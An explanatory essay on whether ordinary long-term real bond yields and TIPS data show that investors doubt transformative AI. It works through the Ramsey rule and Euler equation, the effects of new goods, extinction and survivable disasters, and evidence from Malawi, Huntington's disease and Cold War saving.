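# Do Low Bond Yields Show That Markets Doubt AGI? The Historical Link Between Interest Rates and Growth

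## What low bond yields are said to show about AGI, and the main objection

Some economists use the bond market to judge how soon investors expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They reason that anyone who expected AGI soon would expect either great wealth or the end of humanity, and so would see little point in saving. Few people would then be willing to lend, and governments would have to pay very high interest to borrow for decades. They have not had to, so investors presumably do not expect AGI soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an essay published on 10 January 2023 with the short title *AGI and the EMH*. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that an asset's price already incorporates all public information about it.

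### Real yields and TIPS

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the borrower repays. Most bonds pay fixed sums of money, so their yields have to compensate lenders for expected inflation as well as for waiting. A real yield is the annual return after inflation. It measures the rate at which people trade goods now for goods later, so economists look at real yields on long-term bonds, those with maturities of ten years or more, to learn what investors think about the distant future.

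In the United States, investors can observe real yields in the prices of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). The principal of these Treasury bonds rises and falls with the consumer price index (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *30-Year 1.0% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 2/15/2049*). At maturity, the Treasury pays the original or the adjusted principal, whichever is greater.

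On 20 August 2026, for example, the Treasury sold a TIPS with 29 and a half years to run and a coupon of 2.375%. The financial journalist David Enna calculated in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) that a buyer of $10,000 of face value paid $9,101.51, plus a little accrued interest, for principal that past inflation had raised to $10,305.50. The buyer receives 2.375% a year on principal that grows with prices, and at maturity gains the difference between the price and the principal, for a total real yield of 2.973%. The same bond yielded 2.473% when the Treasury first sold it in February. Its price had since fallen, which raised the yield for new buyers. Enna put the yield on an ordinary 30-year Treasury bond on the day of the August auction at about 5.23%. The two bonds would do equally well if inflation averaged 2.26%, the gap between their yields.

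TIPS yields are imperfect measures of the real interest rate. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that these yields also include compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly. They still prefer them to the usual alternative, which is to subtract a statistical estimate of expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary bond.

### The argument of January 2023

The argument concerns transformative AI, which covers two cases. In the aligned case, AI does what people want and raises world economic growth to about 30% a year or more. At 30%, about ten times the present American growth rate, an economy doubles in under three years. In the unaligned case, AI causes human extinction.

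Bonds are attractive evidence because expectations of either an aligned boom or extinction should move real interest rates in the same direction. Investors' belief in transformative AI has no clear effect on share prices, because extinction would make shares worthless, while an aligned boom might raise their value through higher profits or lower it through higher interest rates.

Economists summarise the link between expectations and rates in the Ramsey rule:

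r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate over some horizon, and g is the growth rate people expect in their consumption. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the rate at which people discount the future. Chow and colleagues include in it the chance of not being alive to enjoy the future, whether through extinction or other causes. The term θ (theta) measures how strongly the interest rate responds to expected growth, and depends on how much people dislike an uneven standard of living. Someone who strongly prefers smooth consumption and expects to be rich in ten years will want to borrow against that wealth now, and will lend only at a high return. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, the real rate is 3% when people are certain that growth will be 2%, and 31% when they are certain it will be 30%.

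The argument then runs:

1. If investors expected transformative AI within the life of a long-term bond, long-term real rates would be high today, whether they expected the aligned or the unaligned case.
2. Long-term real rates are low. At the end of 2022 the 10-year and 30-year real yields in the United States both stood at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 the United Kingdom had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%.
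3. So either investors do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or the market is wrong and long-term real rates ought to be higher.

These steps do not show which of the two possibilities in the conclusion is correct. Chow and colleagues lean towards the first because traders would have a strong incentive to find and exploit such a large mispricing. They estimate that if long yields were three percentage points too low, a correction would shift about $1 trillion of value in the Treasury market alone. In their view, markets are "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, but they claim only that markets do not place particularly high odds on it over 30 to 50 years. They recommend the argument as one model among several.

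A commenter on the essay objected that market prices aggregate what traders think, so if traders assign no probability to transformative AI, prices cannot reflect one. The dispute is over whether markets can forecast AI at all. A simpler problem is that long-term real rates have risen considerably since the essay appeared.

### Are long-term real yields still low?

US real yields, in per cent a year:

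| Maturity | January 2023 | Start of 2025 | 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.29 | about 2.2 | 2.40 |
| 20 years | 1.3 to 1.4 (interpolated) | about 2.4 | 2.75 |
| 30 years | 1.42 | 2.50 | 2.96 |

The August 2026 column comes from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). It reports "constant maturity" yields, which the Treasury calculates by fitting a curve to the market yields of the bonds in circulation and reading off the values at fixed maturities. This gives a 10-year figure even on days when no bond has exactly ten years left. The 10-year figure for January 2023 is a monthly average from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), and the 30-year figures for January 2023 and January 2025 are monthly averages from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 20-year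 value for January 2023 is an estimate based on the maturities on either side of it. The 10-year and 20-year values for the start of 2025 are also approximate. They were calculated backwards from the annual changes in *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) and *20Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026), two pages on a commercial data site, though the official 10-year average for December 2024, 2.09%, is close.

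The 30-year real yield has therefore roughly doubled since January 2023, and yields kept rising after the last date in the table. *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), from ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive of past data releases, gives an average 20-year yield of 2.76% for August 2026 and 2.92% for September.

Bond yields were low in January 2023 but no longer are. The 30-year TIPS yield was below zero for most of 2020 and 2021, with a monthly low of −0.44% in November 2021, and was still recovering when the essay appeared. The yield at the August 2026 auction was the highest for a 30-year TIPS since October 2001. That record is a little less impressive because the Treasury sold no such bonds between late 2001 and February 2010, but a broader measure also shows high yields. The average yield on all TIPS with more than ten years left was 2.94% on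 4 August. According to FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed* (2026), the same measure averaged 3.96% in 2000, 3.13% in 2002 and 2.54% in 2003, and was lower still in every remaining year of that decade.

Ten-year yields look less remarkable. They averaged slightly more in October 2023 (2.41%) than on 4 August 2026, and considerably more in June 2007 (2.69%). Yields across the whole range are better described as ordinary, because they are high for the period since the financial crisis but lower than at the turn of the century, when nobody was pricing in an economy growing by 30% a year. The second premise should therefore be that real yields are far below the level they would reach if investors expected transformative AI, which can be true even if yields are ordinary.

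The rise can be explained without AI-driven growth. Enna attributes the increase during 2026 mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, together with heavier government and corporate borrowing. This is a market commentator's judgement, and he does not try to measure how much each cause contributed, so expected growth may also have contributed.

### The objection from history

The bond-market argument is that investors who expect very fast growth should demand high real rates, and since real rates are ordinary, investors do not expect such growth. This inference from effect to cause works only if expected growth influences rates strongly enough to stand out from everything else that moves them.

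Suppose that real rates barely followed growth in the past. An ordinary yield would then be almost as likely if investors expected a boom as if they expected none, so seeing one should hardly change anyone's estimate of what investors expect. Theory would not save the argument either, because if a theory has failed to describe interest rates under ordinary growth, there is little reason to trust it about growth of 30%.

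Real yields have often moved for reasons other than expectations about growth or AI. Between September and November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, the 10-year TIPS yield rose from a monthly average of 1.85% to 2.89%, which can't sensibly be read as sudden optimism about growth. During 2022 the 30-year yield rose by about two percentage points, which Chow and colleagues themselves attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In their model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds only about 1.1 points to the 30-year rate. An effect of that size could easily be hidden by a rise like the one in 2022, or cancelled by downward pressure from something else. For example, an ageing population may hold rates down by saving more for retirement.

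*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts that the reasoning is simple but objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The Ramsey rule concerns the consumption savers expect, and a forecast of total output is at best a proxy for that.

Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They plotted yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada against subsequent growth, and found that higher yields had tended to precede faster growth. They acknowledged that the observations overlap in time, that growth in the four countries moves together, and that the data don't separate the effect of growth on rates from other influences. The samples are also short. The American series began in 1999, so it covers barely two separate ten-year periods. The essay also cites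 the economist Tyler Cowen's "Third Law", that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong, and attributes it to poor measurement, a problem that inflation-linked bonds partly avoid. Chow and colleagues argued that growth of 30% a year would outweigh the effects of ageing and other forces on rates.

### Halperin's defence in 2026

Basil Halperin, now an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia, returned to the argument in an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said the 30-year real rate was 2.75% that morning, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. That was far below the level he would expect if markets shared the beliefs of people in San Francisco about how soon AI will transform the economy. He thought monetary policy and the fight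 against inflation probably explained the rise since the pandemic.

Halperin called the inference "a simple gut check". He argued that growth of 30%, or even of more than 10%, is so far outside experience that expecting it would certainly push rates up a lot. He did not claim that yields could settle finer questions. If growth reached 5%, above the best years of the late 1990s, it "would be hard" to detect that from interest rates. This concedes much of the objection, because on his account ordinary yields are compatible with investors expecting the largest technology boom in living memory, as long as it stays well short of transformative AI.

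The authors' horizon has also shortened. In 2023 they wrote about the next 30 to 50 years, but in the interview Halperin spoke of the next five or ten years and "maybe even the next 20". He said a rapid acceleration was quite possible in the longer run if AI comes close to automating all human labour.

Halperin directly disputes the claim that rates barely followed growth. In a passage quoted by the economist Scott Sumner in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy* (2026), he says that real rates and growth do line up in the data he and his co-authors collected. The slope is around one, meaning that an extra percentage point of growth goes with an extra percentage point on the real rate. He is careful to call this a correlation. If the estimate is right, that claim is false, at least for the countries and years in his sample, and the disagreement becomes about which data to trust.

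Halperin also described a second way AI can affect interest rates. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres (he mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion), and he thought this was probably raising rates already. Some of the recent rise in real yields may therefore come from AI even if no one expects 30% growth.

The intuitive check depends on θ, the number of percentage points the real rate rises for each point of expected growth. If θ is about one, a firm expectation that growth will go from 2% to 30% adds about 28 points to the real rate. No combination of war, inflation and ageing in the TIPS record has moved yields by nearly enough to hide that. If θ were a tenth as large, the same expectation would add about 2.8 points, which is less than the 30-year real yield has risen since November 2021.

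## How expected growth should raise interest rates

The Ramsey rule assumes that people value an extra unit of consumption less the more they already consume. Economists call this value marginal utility, and θ measures how quickly it falls as consumption grows. If θ is 1, someone whose consumption rises by 1% values an extra unit about 1% less.

### From expected wealth to a higher real rate

Suppose everyone learns today that they will be ten times richer in 20 years. They will want to lend less and borrow more, because extra consumption will matter little to them when the loans are repaid.

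Not everyone who wants to borrow against expected growth can do so, because every borrower needs a lender and the news about the future has not increased the supply of goods today. At the old interest rate, more people want to borrow than to lend, so the rate rises until the amount people want to borrow matches the amount others want to lend. Total consumption may hardly change, but moving consumption from the future to the present becomes much more expensive. The effect should reach all safe long-term lending. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that this includes Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

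Over short periods, growth and real rates can move in opposite directions. When a central bank raises interest rates, real rates rise because prices and wages adjust slowly, and spending falls. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of their essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore look for the effect of growth only in long-term rates.

### The Euler equation

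Someone who lends one unit of consumption for a year gives up its marginal utility today, u′(C₀). With continuous compounding, the loan grows to eʳ units, each worth u′(C₁) next year, and impatience reduces the value of next year's benefits by the factor e^(−ρ). If the benefit exceeded the cost, the person would lend more, and if it fell short, less. At the market rate the two must therefore be equal:

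u′(C₀) = e^(r − ρ) × E[u′(C₁)]

This is the Euler equation, where E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. Economists usually assume that marginal utility is C^(−θ), which falls by θ% for each 1% rise in consumption. If consumption is certain to grow at rate g, marginal utility shrinks by the factor e^(−θg) each year, and the equation reduces to r = ρ + θg.

Keep ρ at 1% and θ at 1, and suppose investors are certain that growth will be 2% for 20 years and 30% for the following 10. The one-year rate is then 3% in each of the first 20 years and 31% in each of the last 10, and the yield on a 30-year bond is the average:

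(20 × 3% + 10 × 31%) / 30 = 12.3%

By the end of the period, people consume 30 times as much as today. An extra unit of consumption is then worth a thirtieth as much to them as it is now, or about a fortieth after allowing for impatience. So investors would pay only about $2.50 today for a safe promise of $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. If growth were 2% throughout, they would pay about $41.

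A 20-year bond would still yield 3% in this example, because it matures before the boom begins. The example assumes investors are certain of both the boom and its date, and investors who doubted either would accept a lower yield. The result also depends on θ, which economists usually set between 0.5 and 5, according to Chow and colleagues.

### Growth that is faster but riskier

When growth is uncertain, the Ramsey rule needs another term. If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve with mean g, the Euler equation gives:

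r = ρ + θg − (θ²/2)Var(g)

The variance, Var(g), measures how widely the possible growth rates are spread. A higher variance lowers the interest rate because people value money most in futures where they are poor. A safe bond pays in those futures too, so investors who fear them accept a lower yield. In ordinary times the effect is tiny. If θ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is two percentage points, it lowers the rate by 0.02 percentage points.

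Transformative AI could greatly increase the precautionary saving that lowers interest rates. If consumption has an even chance of growing by 30% or falling by 20% next year, average growth is 5%, well above the usual 2%. Yet with ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the one-year real rate is about zero. Investors who thought AI might bring either a boom or a deep slump could reasonably accept low yields.

Chow and colleagues show that the real rate must rise if news increases consumption in some futures and reduces it in none, so uncertainty about the size of a boom does not stop the rate from rising. An even chance of 2% or 30% growth gives a rate of about 14%, a little less than average growth would suggest but far above 3%. The main question is therefore whether investors think AI could make them poorer. For this reason, Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, treat expected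 growth and uncertainty about it as separate influences on bond yields.

People also save more because they face individual risks, such as losing a job. In a benchmark model that Chow and colleagues take from the economist Iván Werning, such risks lower the real rate by a fixed amount but do not change how it responds to growth. This precautionary saving may help explain why their own simple model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% without AI, well above the actual rate at the end of 2022. If AI made individual incomes less secure, these risks would lower the real rate by more.

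### Relative consumption and new goods

Even growth that people are certain of raises the real rate only if it lowers marginal utility. It might not do so if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with others', which economists call an external habit. Someone who became three times richer than their neighbours might have little use for another dollar, but might still want it if the neighbours had become three times richer too. In the extreme case, where only the gap between one's own consumption and the average matters, a boom that lifted everyone equally would leave interest rates unchanged. People can also grow used to their own past consumption, which is called an internal habit, but in that case faster growth still raises the real rate.

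A second exception concerns new products. Ramsey (1928), after whom the rule is named, assumed that a community's capacity for enjoyment never changes and that there are no new inventions except those that result from the accumulation of wealth alone. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods on sale at the time would have done little for him, but a small sum of money in an age of antibiotics could have saved his life. People who expect such inventions have a reason to save even if they also expect to be rich.

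The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, adjusts the Ramsey rule to allow for this. In his model people spread their spending over all available products, so marginal utility depends on consumption per product. If consumption and the number of products both double, people have no more of each product than before, and an extra unit is worth as much as it was. With n as the growth rate of the product range, the rule becomes:

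r = ρ + θ(g − n)

Only products that do something new count towards n. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not, because two ordinary loaves would do just as well. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, the real rate would be:

| Consumption growth (g) | Growth of product range (n) | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 1% | 59% |
| 30% | 15% | 31% |
| 30% | 29% | 3% |

An economist who knew ρ but saw only the consumption growth and real rate in the first row would conclude that θ was 1 and predict a 31% rate when growth reached 30%. That prediction would be right only if the product range kept growing half as fast as consumption. The rate would go much higher if AI mainly made existing goods cheaper, and would hardly move if AI produced new goods almost as quickly as it increased consumption.

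In *New goods and asset prices*, Scanlon (2019) reaches a similar result in a model that separates new groups of products from new brands. Growth in product groups raises future marginal utility, so people save more and the safe interest rate falls.

Some evidence suggests that new goods matter in practice. People behave as though θ were high when they choose between safe and risky investments, but as though it were low when they decide how much to save. Trammell observes that an expanding range of products would explain the difference, though so would habits or competition with neighbours. Returns on Treasury bills since 1940 have also been low for a country that has grown so much richer, which Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, takes as a sign that marginal utility has fallen slowly. He acknowledges that people may instead have been saving in case of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

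The conclusion also depends heavily on the interest rate chosen. Trammell and Jones combine interest rates with what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and estimate that the value of an American's remaining life has risen more than fivefold since 1940. If the correct rate were four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the same method would give a fall of more than half in that value.

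New goods would keep interest rates ordinary during a boom only if they offset almost all of the fall in marginal utility that comes with higher consumption. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* judged that new goods have "significantly mitigated but not overturned" this fall in the past. The commenter thought most investors who expected an AI boom would expect the same again, so low rates would still be evidence that few investors expect a boom. Another participant suggested longer lives as a possible exception, because even very rich people would have good reason to save if money could buy extra decades of life.

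### Is growth one thing?

Nicholas Decker goes further in the objection that Marginal Revolution published in January 2025. Growth means better goods as well as more of them. His example is television sets, which have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, so falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

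This holds for some kinds of improvement but not others. Suppose that a television twice as good is worth the same to its owner as two old ones. A future dollar then buys more enjoyment, which encourages saving, but people will already have more enjoyment, which discourages it. If quality improves at rate q and the price index ignores the improvement, the Euler equation gives:

r = ρ + θg + (θ − 1)q

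When θ is 1, the two effects cancel. When θ is 2, quality improvements of 10% a year raise the real rate by 10 percentage points, and when θ is 0.5, they lower it by 5 points. Decker's conclusion therefore requires θ to be below 1, at the bottom of the usual range. If statisticians count the improvement, it becomes part of measured growth and raises the real rate at any value of θ. The argument is stronger for goods that do something new, but even then rates would fall only if the gap between consumption growth and the growth of the product range narrowed.

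Decker's broader point, that growth is not really one thing, has better support. Measured growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though everyone has as much food as before and music as well.

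With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, the long-term real rate in this economy would fall from 11% towards 3% even though people would be better off. Trammell thinks full automation is likely but gives only even odds that measured growth will ever exceed ten times its present rate. Ordinary yields are therefore better evidence against a boom in measured output than against AI that transforms life mainly through new goods.

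### Shortsighted savers and investment demand

Few households plan their saving around what the economy might look like in 30 years. If nobody looked that far ahead, a coming boom would not affect interest rates through saving. Chow and colleagues reply that traders who foresaw the boom would sell long-term bonds, which would push prices down and yields up even if ordinary savers never thought about AI.

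Borrowing by firms can raise rates even if savers don't foresee faster growth. A firm will borrow to build a data centre if it expects the return, after wear and tear, to exceed the real interest rate. When better technology raises the return on new capital, more projects are worth borrowing for, and firms competing for funds bid up the rate.

Savers and firms jointly determine a single interest rate. *Why wait?* (2026) uses the standard growth model, in which people can either consume output or turn it into capital. In its example, someone consumes one unit less today, adds it to the capital stock, and later consumes everything it has produced. The extra goods accumulate at the net return on capital, but each is worth less by then because consumption has grown. Under the best saving plan, the net return on capital must equal ρ + θg, which is the rate given by the Ramsey rule. Calculating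 the effect of expected growth from the Ramsey rule and then adding a further amount for the productivity of capital would therefore count the same return twice.

The economist Tyler Cowen relies on this second route in a newspaper column that predicts a long period of higher real rates. He expects an AI boom to require enormous capital spending, and he regards the productivity of capital as a major influence on real rates. He acknowledges that real rates have generally fallen for four decades and that, in the conventional view, rates fall as societies grow richer because there is more wealth to lend and lending is safer. Households might also save more to own the new capital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose wealth when the technology arrives determines how much automated labour they control.

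Expected growth raises investment demand later than it changes expectations about future consumption. Firms borrow when they are ready to build, so a boom that investors expect in 20 years may add little to firms' borrowing today. Until construction begins, a rise in long-term yields depends mainly on savers and traders who look that far ahead.

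## How expected extinction and survivable disasters move interest rates in opposite directions

An expected boom might not change interest rates if new goods or competition with neighbours kept extra consumption valuable. Neither would matter after extinction, because nobody would be left to consume. Chow and colleagues find that a higher risk of death raises the real interest rate in every type of model they examine, including those in which a boom has no effect. This holds only for a catastrophe that nobody survives. If people expect to survive a disaster and their bonds to pay out, they have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates.

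### Extinction works like impatience

The extinction hazard, h, is the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. Someone who lends for a year gives up consumption today for certain, but benefits from the repayment only if people are still alive. The benefit in the Euler equation therefore has to be multiplied by the chance of survival, e^(−h):

u′(C₀) = e^(r − ρ − h) × E[u′(C₁)]

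The average E now covers only the futures in which humanity survives. If growth in those futures is certain, the equation reduces to:

r = ρ + h + θg

Here ρ stands for impatience alone, because h now covers the risk of extinction. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to the real rate. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate rises from 3% to 4%, and the price of a safe promise of $100 in 30 years falls from about $41 to $30.

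The extinction hazard adds to interest rates without being multiplied by θ. If θ were only a tenth as large as economists usually assume, a boom would hardly move rates, but an extinction hazard of 1% would still raise them by one percentage point. Evidence that rates followed growth weakly in the past therefore does not count directly against the part of the bond-market argument about extinction risk.

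However, expected extinction raises yields only modestly unless it is both likely and close. For a given maturity, the effect depends on the chance that humanity survives until the bond is repaid. A 50% chance of extinction within 10 years adds 6.9 percentage points to the 10-year yield, but a 50% chance within 30 years adds only 2.3 points to the 30-year yield. The actual 30-year yield has risen by more than that since November 2021, so bond traders could have become very pessimistic about humanity's prospects over that period without the yield looking unusual.

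In the essay that first set out their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) model a world where transformative AI may arrive in any of the next 30 years and is either aligned or unaligned. Raising the chance that it is unaligned from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The difference is small because the model sets θ at 1 and growth after aligned AI at 30% a year. Ten years into such a boom, an extra unit of consumption is worth about a twentieth of what it was at the start, so the bond is worth nearly as little to its owner as it would be if AI had caused extinction. With a much lower θ, the gap between the two cases would be wide.

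### Disasters that people survive

Economists studied catastrophes and asset prices long before anyone applied the subject to AI, but they focused mostly on wars and depressions. In 1988, Thomas Rietz proposed that a small chance of economic collapse could explain the equity premium, the extra return investors expect on shares over safe bonds. Robert Barro (2005) took up the idea in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* and argued that it also explains why safe interest rates are so low.

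A rare disaster, in this sense, is a large fall in consumption that people survive and through which safe bonds still pay. Suppose that each year there is a probability p that consumption falls by a fraction b. Marginal utility is then (1−b)^(−θ) times as high as it would otherwise have been, so precautionary saving lowers the yield on a safe bond:

r = ρ + θg − p[(1−b)^(−θ) − 1]

In this formula, g is the growth rate in years without a disaster. If a disaster would cut consumption by 40% and θ is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 2.8 times as much in the disaster as outside it. A 1% annual chance of disaster then raises the average value of next year's repayment by about 1.8% and lowers the real rate by about 1.8 percentage points. If θ is 4, the same risk lowers the rate by 6.7 points.

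In a later version of the paper, *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2005), Barro used the two world wars, the Great Depression and other twentieth-century collapses to estimate how often disasters happen and how large they are. He put the probability at 1.5% to 2% a year and the fall in output per person at 15% to 64%. The table applies the formula to falls of 15% and 64% and to the 40% example, with p at 1% a year.

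| Fall in consumption | Fall in real rate, θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 0.7 points | 1.8 points | 6.7 points |
| 64% | 1.8 points | 6.7 points | 58.5 points |

The last figure is absurd, since nobody would lend at a rate of around −50% when they could store tinned food instead. The result depends heavily on the worst disaster people can imagine, and on the assumption that the bond pays in full when it happens. A government that had lost most of its tax base might well default, and TIPS protect their owners against inflation but not default. In the example with a 40% loss and a θ of 2, the disaster has no effect on the yield if bondholders expect to recover 36% of what they were promised, and raises it if they expect less.

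Barro suggests that disaster risk may explain why expected real interest rates in the United States were low during major wars, such as the Second World War. A simple growth model doesn't easily explain this, because people in the middle of a war should expect consumption to recover and so should want to borrow. The wartime evidence is hard to interpret, though, because during the Second World War the Federal Reserve was holding down Treasury yields and rationing left households with little to spend their money on.

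### Which catastrophe do investors fear?

The definition of transformative AI behind the bond-market argument covers only an economic boom and human extinction. People who worry about AI often have survivable disasters in mind, such as a war or an engineered pandemic that kills many people and wrecks the economy. Chow and colleagues accept that such disasters probably lower real rates, and they limit their claim to extinction. But bond prices combine every future that investors think possible.

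The two fears can cancel out. Take investors with a θ of 2 who think AI creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster that cuts consumption by 40%, and also an extinction hazard of 1.8% a year. The disaster risk lowers the real rate by 1.8 points and the extinction hazard raises it by the same amount, so yields are the same as they would be if investors expected AI to have no effect, even though these investors think humanity has a more than 40% chance of going extinct within 30 years.

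A rise in fear could push yields up or down, depending on how bad people thought the catastrophe would be. In the formulas, the real rate falls faster and faster as the loss of consumption grows from 40% to 64% and beyond, but when there are no survivors, the effect reverses and the rate rises. Real investors are unlikely to draw so sharp a line. Treasury bonds would probably be worthless after a catastrophe that left a few scattered survivors, so the prospect of one would support bond prices no more than the prospect of extinction.

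The level of a single bond yield can't show whether investors fear extinction or a survivable disaster, but other prices can help. Extinction would make every financial asset worthless, so the risk of it can't explain why shares earn more than bonds, whereas a survivable disaster usually hurts shares more than bonds (except for shares in the AI companies that profit from it). Andrews and Farboodi use a related idea to test whether a change in yields comes from the probability of extinction.

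### Should people who expect doom still plan to survive?

Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter objected to the claim that fear of extinction raises interest rates. The commenter argued that people facing extinction should plan for the case in which the world survives, because if it ends, nothing they did with their money will have mattered. The commenter compared this to "playing to your outs" in card games, where a player who can win only by drawing one particular card should play as if that card is coming, because the game is otherwise lost anyway. On this argument, people would keep saving as before, and interest rates would not rise.

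In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob agree that the Earth has an even chance of exploding tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. Alice might reason that she gains $1 million for certain and has only an even chance of losing the house, so she is $250,000 ahead on average. But she might also reason that the deal does her no good if she dies and loses her $500,000 if she survives, so she is $250,000 behind on average.

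The difference depends on what Alice does with the money today. If she puts it in a drawer, the second calculation is right. If she spends it on something she enjoys before tomorrow, she gains something in both futures but gives up the house in only one. Both calculations rest on an implausible assumption. The second assumes that the enjoyment is worth nothing, and the first assumes that a million dollars spent in a single day is worth as much as a million dollars spent over a lifetime.

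Interest rates depend on much smaller trades. Someone who lends the price of a good dinner goes without that dinner whether or not the world survives, but is repaid only if it does. If survival and extinction are equally likely, the lender should want roughly two dinners in return, however carefully they plan for survival. The card player gives up nothing like the first dinner, because the only reward in a card game comes at the end.

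Another commenter worked out how much people would want to rearrange their spending. Suppose Alice has $5 million to spend evenly over 50 years, her θ is 1 and the interest rate is zero. She then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. Her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and, if she is still alive, $91,000 a year afterwards. This raises her expected utility only from 82.5 to 82.9, so the commenter concluded that most people wouldn't bother to change their spending unless they were very confident that the world would end soon.

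The percentage gain in utility is misleading because it depends on where the scale starts. The new plan is worth about as much to Alice as spending 3% more every year for the rest of her life. Many people would take that trouble for such a gain, though others pass up similar gains by neglecting their pensions.

Interest rates can also change a lot even when each person gains little. If everyone learned the same news as Alice, they could not all nearly double their spending, so the interest rate would have to rise until they were content to keep spending $100,000 a year. For a loan repaid just after the five years are up, the rate would have to reach about 15% a year, enough for lenders to double their money if they survived. The commenter's calculation is better evidence that households would react slowly than that the rate should stay at zero.

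Some participants thought Alice would spend the money trying to prevent the explosion, and others doubted that a million dollars would make any difference. This disagreement hardly matters for interest rates, since money spent on prevention today isn't saved either.

The first commenter also argued that natural selection should favour people who plan for survival, since the plans of the others never matter. If so, people might not discount the future for the risk of extinction, even if the Euler equation implies that they should. Whether they do is an empirical question. The commenter suggested studying religious movements that have set a date for the end of the world, but existing research mostly concerns people who expect a shorter or longer life than they had thought.

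### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Some of the best evidence comes from Malawi, where AIDS had greatly shortened lives. Baranov and Kohler, whose 2018 study Chow and colleagues summarise, studied a new AIDS treatment that reached different places at different times. People who gained access to it could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. Ciancio and co-workers ran an experiment that gave accurate information to people who underestimated how long they would live. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock. This experiment isolates the effect of beliefs particularly well because information alone, unlike medical treatment, doesn't make people healthier and therefore able to work and earn more.

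Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that reduces life expectancy to about 60, offers a similar comparison in a rich country. A genetic test can reveal it long before symptoms appear. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who learned at different ages that they carried the gene. Those who found out early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found that each additional year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

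The education results are weaker evidence about the bond market than they seem. A degree is useless after its owner dies, so a person with a short life ahead has good reason to skip college, even if they put the money into a house or shares for their children instead of spending it on themselves. Individual death is a poor model of extinction in that respect, because extinction removes the heirs too. The prospect of individual death should, if anything, reduce financial saving less than the prospect of extinction. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) used a survey of Americans to study saving and found that people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after controlling for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and economic circumstances, though this is only a correlation.

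The Cold War was closer to a shared threat. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even, and by 1989 only 29% did. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) compared people with different levels of fear, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990 with 431 respondents. Those who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving at all, and the same pattern held for changes in their saving and plans for future saving. The relationship remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

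Studies of whole countries point the same way. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of American saving, on the theory that fear makes people less willing to postpone consumption. *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?* (Russett et al., 1994) combined opinion polls with the "Doomsday Clock" of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which reflects experts' view of the danger. It found that expectations of war significantly reduced American saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

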